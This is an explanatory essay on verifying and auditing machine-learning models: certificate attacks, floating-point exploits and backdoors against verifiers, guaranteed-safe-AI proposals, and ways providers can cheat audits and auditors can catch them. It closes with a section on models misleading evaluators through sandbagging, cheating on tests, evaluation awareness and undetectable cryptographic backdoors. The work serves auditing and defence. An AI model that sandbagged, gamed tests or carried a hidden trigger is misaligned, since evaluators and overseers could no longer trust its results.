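An attacker can also use a radius to narrow the search for adversarial examples. The attack in *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) skips the region certified as safe. Once it finds an adversarial example, it computes that example's own radius. Every input within that radius gets the same wrong answer, so the attacker can move back towards the original picture within it and make the change harder to detect.

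The attack found the smallest change 74% more often than comparable attacks, and its median change was more than 10% smaller. But the attacker needs considerable access. The researchers assumed that an attacker facing randomized smoothing could calculate gradients and knew the noise level at least roughly. They assumed white-box access, including to the certificates, for attacks on interval bounds.

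They concluded that companies should keep certificates and the underlying class probabilities confidential. That may slow down an attacker who has no copy of the model, but one who has a copy can compute the radii without help, so a defence that depends on hiding them violates Kerckhoffs' principle. Secrecy would also make it harder for outsiders to check the provider's claims. Publishing the overall test results but not the radius of each live input seems a reasonable compromise.

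Testers can use the same attack to judge how tight a certificate is. The certificate gives a lower bound on the distance from an input to the nearest one the model classifies differently, and a successful attack gives an upper bound. If the two bounds are close, a better verification method could raise the lower bound only slightly.

### How much of the argument survives

A defender of certificates can answer that the guarantee is exact within its threat model and that the complaint is about how people read it. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), a survey, defines certified robustness as a mathematical proof that a model gives reliable outputs under a certain threat model. Because the threat model is part of the definition, an attack outside it does not refute the certificate. But a classifier that ignores its input can also be certified, and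 calling its output "reliable" is misleading, which gives the complaint some support.

Researchers can expose useless classifiers by reporting certified accuracy, which counts only correct answers. A classifier that always gives the same answer would score 10% on ten equally common classes. For security, a certified accuracy of 66% at radius r means that an attacker who starts from a randomly chosen test image and can't change it by more than r will fail at least 66% of the time, whatever method they use.

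If the threat model is right, a radius larger than r proves that the attacker hasn't changed the answer. Cullen and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that the absence of a certificate is the only reliable information a certification technique can give at present. But they are right that a certificate can't show that an answer is correct, that an attacker who exceeds the radius can obtain a certificate for a wrong answer, and that certificates can make attacks somewhat more efficient. An institution should therefore rely on certified accuracy over a labelled test set, at a radius that matches what attackers can do, and shouldn't treat the radius of a live input as a sign that the input is genuine.

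Their broader claim, that certificates may harm security, is much less certain. They expect buyers to become complacent and neglect other defences, and they compare this with privacy guarantees that companies use mainly as advertising. This is plausible, but they offer no study of how people who buy or approve models interpret certificates. They also argue that researchers can't ignore non-experts just because the tools are built for experts, since non-experts will eventually make decisions based on the results. An official who sees the word "certified" on a test report could easily think an authority has approved the model.

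### When the proof and the running network differ

The proofs discussed so far have been correct, but a proof can also be wrong about the network that actually runs, because many verifiers ignore rounding in the computer's arithmetic. Because of rounding, even adding the same numbers in a different order can slightly change the result.

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) used these tiny differences to attack verified networks. They trained one network on handwritten digits and another on CIFAR-10, and for each network took 32 images on which an exact verifier had certified it as robust. They adjusted the brightness of each image until the verifier could only just prove robustness, then searched the supposedly safe region for an input that the network would misclassify because of rounding errors. They ran each network in five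 standard ways and found a counterexample to the verifier's claim in 82 of 320 cases. The number ranged from 8 of 64 cases with one method to 32 of 64 with a method that runs faster but makes larger rounding errors.

These counterexamples lie extremely close to the boundary between two classes, so an ordinary user would rarely encounter one. Leaving a safety margin helps somewhat. Another verifier, which uses linear relaxations and so leaves some slack in its bounds, proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digit images but for none of the images with adjusted brightness, so it certified none of those falsely. Jia and Rinard nevertheless warn against proving robustness for a radius of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999, because nobody has shown that the rounding error is always smaller than the gap.

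Such a margin is even less reliable if the provider designs the network to deceive the verifier. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, built networks of this kind and explicitly had certification by an authority in mind. They exploited the fact that a computer can lose a small number when it adds it to a very large one. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic,

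(10¹⁷ + 1) − 10¹⁷ = 0, but (10¹⁷ − 10¹⁷) + 1 = 1

A network that contains such a sum has a hidden switch whose position depends on the order of the additions. The provider controls that order when the network runs in a product, and the verifier may use a different order.

Zombori and colleagues tested 8,500 settings of a small network with each of three mathematical solvers inside the same verifier. Every time, the verifier wrongly certified that the network gave the same answer for all valid inputs. They then attached the switch to a network that reads handwritten digits, as a backdoor triggered by brightening a single pixel. The extended network passed verification just as the original had. An inspector could spot the suspiciously large parameters in the simplest version, but the researchers also found ways to make them less obvious.

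They propose defending against this particular attack by changing all the parameters by a very small random amount. This should hardly affect an honestly trained network, but it should disrupt the switch, which depends on a precise balance between large numbers. However, they expect other numerical attacks to exist, and think that exact verification has to account for every detail of the computation.

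A verifier can account for rounding errors by rounding each bound outwards, so that the true value always lies between the bounds. The result then holds only for a stated way of running the network, and new hardware or a faster software library may invalidate it. Developers can also restrict a network to coarse values that a computer handles without rounding errors. Jia and Rinard give the example of networks with only two possible parameter values, but these can be hard to verify for other reasons, as was the case for the traffic-sign networks in the 2026 verification contest. An institution that accepts a proof should at least record the software, hardware and number format that it covers.

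### What should the proof be about?

Even a flawless proof about the running network covers only the property that someone wrote down. For small changes to a picture, that property is the short formula that defines a robustness certificate. People want two pictures of the same sign to get the same answer, and the formula is a stand-in for that. The attack by Ghiasi and colleagues exploits the difference between this formula and what people want.

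A certifier might want to prove that a language model gives no dangerous help, but no formula exists for this requirement. Whether an answer is dangerous depends on who reads it, what they already know and what equipment they have. The same paragraph about a toxic chemical may help a doctor treat a patient or help someone else commit murder. Several harmless answers may also add up to a dangerous one, so proving that each answer is harmless on its own would not rule out an attack that splits a request into parts.

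One workaround is to replace "dangerous" with a second model's score for each answer. The requirement then becomes the mathematical statement that the score stays below a threshold for every input, which a verifier could in principle prove. But an attacker can look for a dangerous answer that the second model scores as harmless. The system then fails even though the proof is valid, so the institution has to test the second model against adaptive attacks, as it would an ordinary filter.

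Requirements are much easier to state exactly for narrow tasks. A developer can specify that two programs must always produce the same output, or that a login system must reject anyone without the right credentials. Sometimes a whole system has a clear requirement even if its parts do not. An engineer can write down that a car must not hit anything, even though nobody can define every image of a pedestrian.

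### Guaranteed safe AI

A robustness certificate covers only a model's inputs and outputs, whereas a requirement such as not hitting anything with a car concerns events in the world. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose proofs about such events. Their approach needs a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it won't.

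For a self-driving car, the world model would describe the road, the weather, the other vehicles and how they may move. The specification would include traffic rules and limits on the risk of collision. Monitors in the car would check whether the world model's assumptions still held and switch to a simpler backup system if not.

Under the proposal, the verifier can check each output of an AI system, so no one has to understand or verify the whole system. For example, a language model that translates a program from one programming language to another could also supply a proof that the two programs do the same thing. A small, conventional program checks the proof, so the check works even if the language model is untrustworthy or incompetent. Finding such proofs has been slow and expensive work for specialists, but Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to do much of it.

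"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks verification methods on a scale from 0, where there is no quantitative guarantee, to 10, where people can also read and check the proof. Automated red-teaming without access to the model's internals is at level 4, and strong guarantees start at level 8. A correct robustness certificate would probably reach level 9, but it has no world model and a very narrow specification, so it gives strong proof of a limited claim.

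**Is the world too complicated to model?** Dalrymple and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They answer first that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof that covers n steps holds in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

The model therefore has to be very accurate. With an error probability of one in 10,000 per step, the guarantee falls to 37% after 10,000 steps, which a system that acts once a second would reach in under three hours. The true figure could be higher, because the formula gives only a lower limit and many modelling errors would do no harm, but the institution couldn't use the proof to claim more than 37%. An attacker can also look for situations in which the model is wrong, so an error rate measured in ordinary use may be far below the rate under attack.

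Their second answer is less convincing. They argue that an AI system that can carry out complicated, dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well, so accurate models must be possible. But a dangerous system needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, while a safety proof has to cover every plan the system might choose and every way people might respond.

They also say that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model only makes them explicit. That is true, and explicit assumptions would help an auditor, who can challenge them more easily than hidden ones. But this doesn't show that the assumptions will be accurate enough to make the proof worth the effort.

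Human behaviour is too complex for a model that is both accurate and easy to understand, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest considering a set of possible behaviours and proving safety for each, without predicting what a person will do. But almost no useful advice will pass if the set includes everything a person might do with that advice, and an attacker may choose any behaviour the set leaves out.

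Dalrymple and colleagues consider how to specify formally that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. They acknowledge that this would need a very detailed model of the world. Requiring only that the chatbot never gives advice it "believes" to be harmful would need a reliable way to read beliefs from a model's internal computations, which is difficult. Simpler substitutes for harm may work well until a capable system optimises against them, after which it can satisfy the substitute and still give harmful advice. They reply that most approaches to safety need some formal statement of the goal, and that AI could help by proposing specifications and finding cases where two of them conflict. Adaptive testing, though, can do without a formal definition of harm, since a person can read an answer and recognise that it is dangerous.

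Attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical weaknesses in the hardware that the proofs didn't cover. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss extending the proofs down to chips and sensors that reveal tampering. This would close some gaps but greatly increase how much engineers have to model and verify.

Verification contests already include small problems with the same elements, such as the control systems in the 2026 contest, but these are much simpler than a chatbot or a car in traffic.

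Dalrymple led the most direct attempt to build the larger version, the Safeguarded AI programme at the United Kingdom's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes in its revised plan, *Safeguarded AI*, that the original aim in early 2024 was to show that frontier AI could have a real economic impact in business-critical and safety-critical fields. ARIA began choosing a team to develop the machine learning for this, but stopped shortly before applications closed. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) explained that the programme's leaders had come to expect that ordinary progress in AI would soon supply many of the capabilities they needed, and thought it more likely than not that no applicant would succeed.

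ARIA said it made the decision because AI was improving faster than it had expected, so the decision doesn't show that the approach failed. But the programme did drop part of its original route to a demonstration. ARIA says on its *Safeguarded AI* page that the core mission, a mathematical toolkit for assurance, is unchanged. It expects the first applications to be in cybersecurity and microelectronics, where engineers can often write down precisely what a program or a chip must do.

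## Can a provider cheat an audit, and how can an auditor prevent it?

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of evading its emissions tests. Before a manufacturer may sell a car, testers run it on a chassis dynamometer, which lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place, and measure the exhaust. The car follows a published speed profile, such as an American one that imitates city driving for 1,877 seconds and 11.04 miles. Publishing the profile makes the test fair and repeatable, but it also means manufacturers know exactly what the car will have to do.

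In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues analysed Volkswagen's engine software, which used signs such as the time and distance driven to recognise the test. When those signs were missing, the software switched off some of the emission controls, and some cars then emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. Regulators call such a mechanism a defeat device. Volkswagen had a practical reason to use one. According to a complaint by New York's attorney general, the soot filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles at normal load, but the rules required 120,000.

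Measuring a car's exhaust in a laboratory can't expose a defeat device, because the car is clean during the test. Contag and colleagues found the device by reading the engine software. They wrote a program that searches the software without running it, and the program flagged a potential defeat device in 406 of 926 versions. They could do this because engineers had written the software line by line and technical documents describing it had reached car enthusiasts. An auditor can't search a learned model for a line that recognises the test, because its behaviour comes from parameters that nobody wrote by hand.

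The other response was to make the test harder to recognise. Since September 2017, European approval has combined the laboratory test with a drive on ordinary roads, during which portable instruments measure the exhaust (Giechaskiel, Clairotte and colleagues, *Framework for the assessment of PEMS (Portable Emissions Measurement Systems) uncertainty*, 2018). *EU*, DieselNet's reference page on European emission rules, credits the road test with a large improvement in diesel cars' compliance. Road measurements are less exact, so the rules at first let a car emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road test, a factor that has since fallen to 1.10.

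A valid road test must still meet published conditions on driving style and altitude, so manufacturers know roughly what to expect. In *VW defeat devices*, the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, calls for rigorous enforcement tests outside the approval process as well.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, improved its results on a test without showing the examiner anything false, according to a Reuters investigation reprinted by Carrier Management (2025). Meta runs a public library of the advertisements on its platforms. According to its internal documents, Japanese regulators searched this library as a "simple test" of how well Meta dealt with scams. Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used to find fraudulent advertisements. They then ran these searches repeatedly and deleted the apparent scams they found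 from both the library and the platforms. Eventually they went four days without finding any.

Japan didn't introduce the identity checks for advertisers that Meta had feared. According to Meta's documents, such checks would cost about $2 billion worldwide, plus up to 4.8% of revenue. Meta later compiled keyword lists for other countries to imitate the searches regulators there might run.

Meta told Reuters that removing scams from the library is not misleading, because they are also removed from the platforms, and that fewer scams in the library mean fewer on the platforms. The deletions did protect some users, but the number of scams in a search indicates the number on the platforms only if the search results are a fair sample, which they no longer are once staff clean up those particular results. The European Commission has since made a preliminary finding that Meta's handling of scam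 advertisements in general breaches EU law, which Meta "firmly" rejects, according to WPXI's *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads*.

### How few answers a provider has to change

A provider can cheat a machine learning audit by sending the auditor altered answers while leaving the model that customers use unchanged. According to *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025), regulators usually have to announce an audit in advance, so the provider can often tell which queries come from the auditor.

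Suppose an auditor checks whether hiring software recommends men and women at similar rates. The rule allows a difference of at most 0.10 between the two rates, which is called the demographic parity gap. The auditor submits 400 applications, half from men and half from women. The software recommends 106 of the 200 men (53%) and 84 of the 200 women (42%), so the gap is 0.11 and the provider should fail. If the provider changes two of the men's results from "yes" to "no", the men's rate drops to 52%, the gap drops to 0.10, and the provider passes.

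Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, give the general rule. If d is the true gap, ε the permitted gap and n_min the number of queries from the smaller group, the provider has to change at least

m ≥ (|d| − ε) · n_min

answers. One changed answer moves a group's rate by one divided by the size of the group, so small groups make cheating easier. If only 40 of the 400 applications came from women, changing one woman's result would move their rate by 2.5 percentage points, and a single false answer would hide the excess. A larger audit doesn't solve the problem. With 4,000 balanced queries the provider has to change 20 answers instead of two, but that is still only 0.5% of them, and a program can do it automatically.

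### Canaries

An auditor can catch false answers by including canaries, queries whose true answers the auditor already knows. The best way to get them is to submit an application as an ordinary customer before the audit and record the result. If the provider gives a different answer to the same application during the audit, the auditor has evidence of manipulation. Godinot and colleagues also suggest paying people to label queries, but an honest provider's model may give answers that differ from those labels.

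If the provider changes m of n answers and the auditor has k canaries, the chance of catching at least one change is roughly

1 − (1 − q·m/n)ᵏ

where q is the probability that the provider can't tell a canary from any other query. With 20 canaries among 400 queries and q = 1, the auditor has about a 10% chance of catching two changed answers and a 64% chance of catching 20. A provider that needs to hide an excess of 0.01 therefore runs little risk, while one that needs to hide 0.10 will probably be caught.

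Adding more canaries helps, but slowly. To have a 95% chance of catching two changes, the auditor would need to know the true answers to 311 of the 400 queries, which would leave little reason to query the provider. The provider may also be able to spot canaries if it keeps records of customers' queries. It can then look for audit queries that match earlier ones and leave those answers unchanged, which lowers q. The auditor can make this harder by submitting the canaries from many unconnected accounts, or by submitting them as a customer only after the audit.

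### Keeping the auditor's knowledge private

An auditor who cannot use the system as a customer may still know roughly what good answers look like. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues studied an auditor who has a set of correctly labeled examples. The auditor asks the provider about these examples, then checks whether the answers are fair and whether they disagree with the labels more often than a competent model's would. Too many disagreements suggest that the provider has changed answers to look fair.

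This works only if the provider doesn't know the labels. If the auditor uses a public dataset, the provider can look up the labels and work out a set of answers that is fair and close enough to the labels to look honest. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues proved that such a set always exists if a fair and competent model is possible.

Even with private labels, the auditor has to tolerate honest mistakes, and the provider can use that tolerance to cheat. Suppose good models make mistakes on 15% of cases, so the auditor accepts up to 150 mistakes on 1,000 queries, 500 per group. A provider whose model makes 120 mistakes can change 30 answers and stay within the limit, even if every change adds a mistake. Those 30 changes can hide a gap of 0.06 between the groups. On an easy task, where good models make mistakes on 2% of cases, the provider can change far fewer answers.

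In the paper's idealised geometric model, the auditor has no chance of catching the provider if the labels show no gap between the groups, because changing the provider's answers to make them fair doesn't move them away from the labels.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested the method with census data, where models predicted whether someone has a job, and with photographs of celebrities, where models predicted features such as a smile. To simulate a cheating provider, they took four published methods for making a model fairer and applied them only to the answers in the audit. These changes could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. For four cases, they plotted how large a gap the provider could hide without detection in audits of 100 to 5,000 queries. This gap shrank to zero as the audit grew when the model predicted a smile, which is easy to recognise. In the other three cases, the provider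 could still hide a gap from the largest audit.

These results may be too favourable to the auditor. The auditor set the maximum error rate at that of the most accurate model the researchers had trained, so an honest provider with a slightly worse model could also fail the check.

### Hiding the audit queries

A provider that doesn't know which answers the auditor will look at can't change just those. Godinot and colleagues propose a protocol based on this idea. The auditor and provider agree on a large set of applications, say 2,000. The provider runs its model on all of them and sends the auditor a cryptographic digest, a short code that fixes the answers without revealing them. The auditor then picks 400 applications at random and retrieves only those answers, without the provider finding out which ones.

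The last step uses private information retrieval. Suppose the provider holds five answers, 1, 0, 1, 1 and 0, and the auditor wants the third. The auditor sends the list 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 with every number encrypted, so the provider can't see where the 1 is. The encryption lets the provider multiply each answer by the matching encrypted number and add up the results without decrypting anything. The total is an encrypted copy of the third answer, which only the auditor can read. The auditor can also use the digest to check that the provider hasn't changed any answers since committing to them.

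The cryptography takes little computation. In Godinot and colleagues' measurements, the exchange took about a thousandth of a second for a 128-kilobyte database, which could hold about a million yes-or-no answers, and 3.6 seconds for 8 gigabytes. The provider's main extra work is running its model on 2,000 applications instead of 400. The auditor still sees only 400 answers, so the protocol doesn't reveal more about a secret model than an ordinary audit.

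A provider has to change 10 of 2,000 answers to lower the gap by 0.01 over the whole candidate set. This is the same share as 2 of 400, so the canaries are no more likely to detect the changes. But the gap varies between random selections of 400, and a provider that only just meets the limit on the candidate set will fail about half the time, so it has to leave a margin below the limit.

If the software recommends about half of each group, the gap in the selection has a standard deviation of about 4.5 percentage points. To pass 95% of the time, the provider must bring the gap in the candidate set about 7.4 points below the limit. In the hiring example, this means changing about 84 of the 2,000 answers instead of 10, which raises the chance that 20 canaries detect the changes from 10% to 58%.

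Godinot and colleagues' theorem gives a number of changes that is enough for the provider to pass with probability at least 1 − δ:

(|d| − ε + √(2 ln(4/δ)/n_min)) · N_min

where N_min is the size of the smaller group in the candidate set. The square root is the provider's safety margin. The paper presents the theorem as proof that cheating requires many more changes, but it proves only that this number suffices, and a smaller one may too. With 200 queries per group and a 95% chance of passing, the margin is 0.21. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a provider that faces a limit of 0.10, because it can't bring a gap down to less than zero.

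The same problem affects the paper's experiments, which used three datasets and assumed that the provider wanted to hide half of its gap. By the paper's figures, the theorem's margin was unattainable in all seven cases, so the researchers assumed that the provider would remove the whole gap in the candidate set, rather than the half it would remove in an ordinary audit. Because the audit set contained half of the candidates, this assumption alone doubles the share of changed answers. The table gives the resulting chances of detection, which the researchers calculated with the canary formula rather than measured in trials with a cheating provider.

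| Prediction and groups compared | True gap | 20 canaries: ordinary audit | 20 canaries: hidden queries | 50 canaries: ordinary audit | 50 canaries: hidden queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rearrest, by race | 0.164 | 37% | 60% | 68% | 90% |
| Credit card default, by gender | 0.028 | 9% | 17% | 20% | 36% |
| Hate speech, by language | 0.008 | 0.6% | 1.1% | 1.5% | 2.8% |

Hiding the queries therefore helps most when the provider has a lot to hide. It helps only if the candidate set resembles the cases customers submit, because the provider can see that set and may treat it differently from everything else. Running the whole model on encrypted queries would remove the need for a candidate set, but for a neural network this takes at least one encrypted matrix multiplication per layer for every query, while retrieving a stored answer takes only one in total.

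### Is the audited model the one customers use?

A provider could also build a fairer model for the audit and keep using the old one for customers. To rule this out, the auditor needs a way to verify that the audited model is the one customers use.

**Zero-knowledge proofs.** The provider first publishes a commitment, a short code computed from the model's parameters. Nobody can work out the parameters from the code, and the provider can't find other parameters that produce the same code. With each answer, the provider supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the committed model gives this output for this input but reveals nothing else about the parameters. To construct the proof, the provider writes the model's computation as a long list of simple equations and proves that it knows numbers that satisfy all of them.

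These proofs require a lot of computing because they have to cover every step of the computation, and a large language model carries out billions of multiplications for each word. Godinot and colleagues warn that cryptographic methods may add significant computation and need the provider's active cooperation. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues consider these methods intrusive and technically restrictive, and wrote in 2025 that they had not yet been adopted.

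Spot checks can reduce the number of proofs needed. The provider first commits to all its answers, and the auditor then demands proofs for a random selection. If the provider has changed 20 of 400 answers, 55 proofs give a 95% chance of catching it. If it has changed only two, the auditor needs 311 proofs for the same chance, which is also the number needed for canaries.

A proof given only to the auditor shows that the audited answers came from the committed model, but customers may still be getting answers from another one. To detect this, customers would need proofs tied to the same commitment, or at least a way to request one for a disputed answer. Godinot and colleagues mention a protocol by Franzese and colleagues that addresses this problem directly by checking fairness on the data a model receives in use.

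**Trusted hardware.** Some processors can run a program in a protected area that even the machine's owner can't read or change. The processor computes a hash of the loaded program and model and signs it with a key its manufacturer built in. An auditor or customer can check the signature and compare the hash with the audited model's. This process, called attestation, usually takes much less computation than a proof because the model runs more or less normally.

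Attestation requires everyone to trust the hardware manufacturer, and the provider often has physical access to the machine. The signed code also has to cover everything that affects the answers. If a filter outside the protected area changes some answers before they reach customers, the attestation is still valid, but the audit no longer describes what customers get.

Neither method would have caught Volkswagen's cheating, because its cars ran the same software on the road as in the laboratory. An attestation would have correctly confirmed that the tested software was the software in use. Both methods can detect a swapped model, but not a model that behaves differently when it is being tested. A model can behave this way even if the provider didn't intend it.

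**Statistical tests of identity.** An auditor with only black-box access can send the same queries through the audit channel and through ordinary customer accounts, then compare the answers. If two classifiers disagree on 1% of ordinary inputs, 300 queries have about a 95% chance of revealing at least one difference. This follows from the rule of three, with disagreements counted instead of failures.

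Auditors need to repeat questions more often when testing language models, because these models can give different answers to the same question. Suppose a model answers "yes" to a question 60% of the time in the audit channel and 50% of the time for customers. The auditor needs about 390 answers from each channel to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Comparing many questions at once can reduce this number.

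A difference in the model's answers doesn't prove that the provider cheated, because a routine update or a change of hardware can also alter some of them. The auditor therefore has to ask for an explanation. A provider that changes its model's behaviour on only a few inputs will pass unless the auditor happens to try one of them.

### Choosing a convenient model

A provider can also cheat with a real model that gives the auditor the same answers as everyone else. Suppose a bank refuses someone a loan and the applicant goes to court. The bank trains 2,000 models, many of them about equally accurate. Some would approve the applicant and some wouldn't, and the bank shows the court one that wouldn't. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) calls this soft manipulation, and uses "hard manipulation" for editing a trained model's parameters to change a chosen result.

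Hard manipulation works because a large model has more parameters than it needs. Many models compute a score by adding up features, each multiplied by a weight. If applicant A has the features (1, 1) and applicant B has (1, 0), raising the second weight raises A's score and leaves B's unchanged. Chou and colleagues proved that any one person's score can be changed without changing anyone else's in the data if the model has enough adjustable weights and that person's features aren't a combination of other people's. On four datasets covering credit, income and rearrest, they could reverse the decision for any person in the validation data except one while worsening the model's error score by at most 1%.

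Soft manipulation affects fewer people but is much harder to expose. Chou and colleagues trained about 2,400 to 2,800 models for each dataset and kept those whose error score was within 1% of a reference model's. The table shows the share of people for whom at least one of these models reversed the reference model's decision. The last column counts only models that also passed four checks, three on accuracy and calibration and one on fairness.

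| Decision | Error score only | With four further checks |
|---|---|---|
| Home-equity credit | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| Rearrest | 38.4% | 22.9% |
| Income above $50,000 | 4.6% | 3.4% |
| German consumer credit | 48.5% | 35.0% |

Each reversal may require a different model, so a bank couldn't reverse all these decisions at once. The results also raise a problem for honest providers. If equally accurate models disagree about an applicant, the data don't settle the decision, so it depends on which model the provider happened to choose.

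The choice of model can also change a scientific estimate. Chou and colleagues used data on California wildfires from 2003 to 2020 to estimate how much of the risk of extreme fire growth is due to climate change. The reference model's estimate was 32%. Among models with nearly the same error score, estimates ranged from −11%, which would mean that climate change had lowered the risk, to 48%. Adding further checks narrowed the range to between 1% and 32%. The estimate is hard to test partly because it depends on predictions for a climate without human influence, and nobody has observations from such a climate. A company facing a lawsuit over its emissions would have an interest in a low estimate.

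Chou and colleagues also worked out what access an auditor needs to detect each kind of manipulation. An auditor with only black-box access can detect neither, because the selected or edited model answers every query consistently. With the training data and code, an auditor can retrain the model and discover that its parameters don't match the edited ones. But retraining will exactly reproduce a model that the provider selected from thousands. To detect the selection, the auditor needs a plan that the provider registered before training, listing which models it would try and how it would choose between them. Chou and colleagues found no field whose rules require such a plan for model approval.

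Pre-registration suits a single analysis, such as evidence in a court case, but is less practical for products that change every few weeks. For such products, Chou and colleagues recommend that companies keep dated copies of their models, so that a court can examine the one that made a disputed decision. The company then can't train a more favorable model after the dispute begins and present it as the original.

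They also tested Reconcile, an algorithm that settles disagreements between two models by checking both against real outcomes. It usually favoured the reference model, but on the rearrest data, a model chosen to reverse someone's decision won 31% of the time, compared with 7.5% for a random alternative. The comparison exaggerates the manipulator's advantage, because many of the random alternatives agreed with the reference model from the start, leaving no disagreement to settle.

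### Training on the test questions

A provider may also train its model on the questions in a test, deliberately or because they were on web pages it collected. Researchers call this contamination. If the model has memorised the answers to a share s of the questions and gets a share a of the others right, its score is

s + (1 − s)a

A model that can answer 70% of such questions without having memorised them scores 79% if it has memorised the answers to 30% of the test. The memorised answers don't look suspicious, because they are correct.

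An auditor with black-box access can look for signs that a model has already seen the test questions by writing new ones of the same kind and comparing the scores. With 1,000 old and 1,000 new questions, a drop from 79% to 70% is far too large to be chance, but with only 100 new questions it could be. At either size, the new questions may also just be harder. Having other models answer both sets helps to check this, provided those models haven't seen the old questions.

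If the auditor can see the probability a model assigns to a text, they can test more directly whether it was trained on the test questions. Many test collections list their questions in an arbitrary order. If a model hasn't seen the collection, the published order is no more likely than any other to get the highest probability, so there is only a 1% chance that it will get a higher probability than all of 99 random orders. The method can miss a provider that shuffled or reworded the questions before training.

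An auditor with access to the training data can search it for the test questions, but a search for exact wording misses reworded copies, and the provider might not hand over all of its data. Keeping the questions secret until the test is usually simpler, although a provider that runs the test on its own computers can record them and train on them before the next test.

### Submitting many variants

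On a public leaderboard, which ranks models by test score, a provider can submit many versions of a model and publicise only the best. Each score is genuine, but the highest is partly due to luck. Suppose the test has 1,000 questions and every version can answer 70% of questions like them. The standard deviation of a score is then about 1.4 percentage points. If the scores are independent, the best of 20 versions will score about 72.7% on average, and the best of 100 about 73.6%.

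In practice the versions answer the same questions and make many of the same mistakes, so the gain is smaller than it would be if their scores were independent. If the correlation between their scores is 0.75, the gain is about half as large. That can still move a model up several places when the leading models have similar scores.

Even white-box access to the winning model doesn't reveal how many others the provider tried. The leaderboard's organiser has to record every submission, including those under other names, and either publish all the scores or limit the number of submissions. Retesting the winner on new questions also works, because gains made by chance on the old questions don't carry over.

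The consequences are more serious when the result is an approval instead of a ranking. Suppose an unsafe system has a 5% chance of passing an audit, and the provider can commission as many independent audits as it likes and show the authority only a pass. After 20 audits, the provider has a 64% chance of at least one pass. The authority can prevent this by requiring the provider to register each audit before it starts and report the result, so that the authority sees the failures as well as any passes.

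## Can the system under test mislead its evaluators?

Even if a provider registers every audit, reports every failure and submits the same model that its customers use, the model's own behavior may make the test misleading. Suppose an examiner gives a language model fifty exercises to measure how well it can break into computers. A model with a backdoor may score normally and misbehave only when someone later sends the trigger. A sandbagging model solves fewer exercises than it could, so it looks less dangerous than it is. A model that cheats, for instance by finding the file that holds the answers, looks more capable than it is. Evaluation awareness, the ability to tell a test from ordinary use, changes the score only if the model acts on it.

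Each of these behaviours needs its own check, because evidence of one is weak evidence about the others, even though people often treat them as a single problem called deception. An examiner can try to raise a sandbagging model's score with better instructions or more training, but this does nothing to reveal a backdoor, which may be impossible to find at all.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

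*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company returns an accurate model but keeps a secret key that lets it alter a few digits of any application, such as the last digits of the requested amount, so that the model approves the loan. The company could sell this service to applicants.

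The paper compares an honest training method, which produces a classifier h, with a dishonest one, which produces a classifier h̃ and a key k. A program called Activate uses the key to turn any input x into a nearby input x′ that gets a different answer:

x′ = Activate(x, k) and h̃(x′) ≠ h̃(x)

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient program can distinguish h̃ from h noticeably better than by guessing. "Efficient" is a technical term that roughly covers every test anyone could run in practice.

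The result depends on the examiner's access. With black-box access, it holds for any model. The company uses a digital signature, a string of digits that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message but that anyone can check. It adds a routine to the model that checks whether the least significant digits of an input form a valid signature on the rest. If they do, the model gives the answer the company wants, and otherwise it behaves exactly as before. If a random string passes the check with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, an examiner who had sent a billion random inputs every second since the Big Bang would have about one chance in 800 billion of triggering the backdoor. Even an examiner who has seen some triggered inputs can't make a new one without forging a signature. This black-box result doesn't cover an examiner with white-box access, who might notice the added routine.

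Goldwasser and colleagues also proved a white-box result, which is stronger but covers far fewer models. An examiner who sees the parameters, the training data and even the random numbers used in training still can't detect the backdoor. The proof covers two simple kinds of model that start from a layer of random numbers, one of them a network with a single hidden layer of ReLUs. The company runs the unaltered training program on unaltered data and tampers only with the random numbers, which it draws so that they contain a faint hidden pattern. Anyone who could tell these numbers from truly random ones could also solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is intractable.

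Undetectable backdoors limit what anyone can prove about robustness. Suppose a training method produces networks without adversarial examples, and a dishonest provider can plant an undetectable backdoor in them. Every input to the backdoored network then has an adversarial example nearby. If a fast verifier that never makes mistakes could prove the honest network robust, it could not prove the same of the backdoored one, so it would distinguish the two. No fast test can do that when the backdoor is undetectable, so no such verifier can exist for networks of that kind.

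The 2022 theorem does not cover deep networks examined with white-box access, rests on unproven (though widely trusted) cryptographic assumptions, and requires a trainer who tampers on purpose. It therefore does not show that every model may contain a backdoor that white-box examiners can't find. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa also point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) that, in one of the two white-box constructions, someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides, so the key gives its owner no real advantage.

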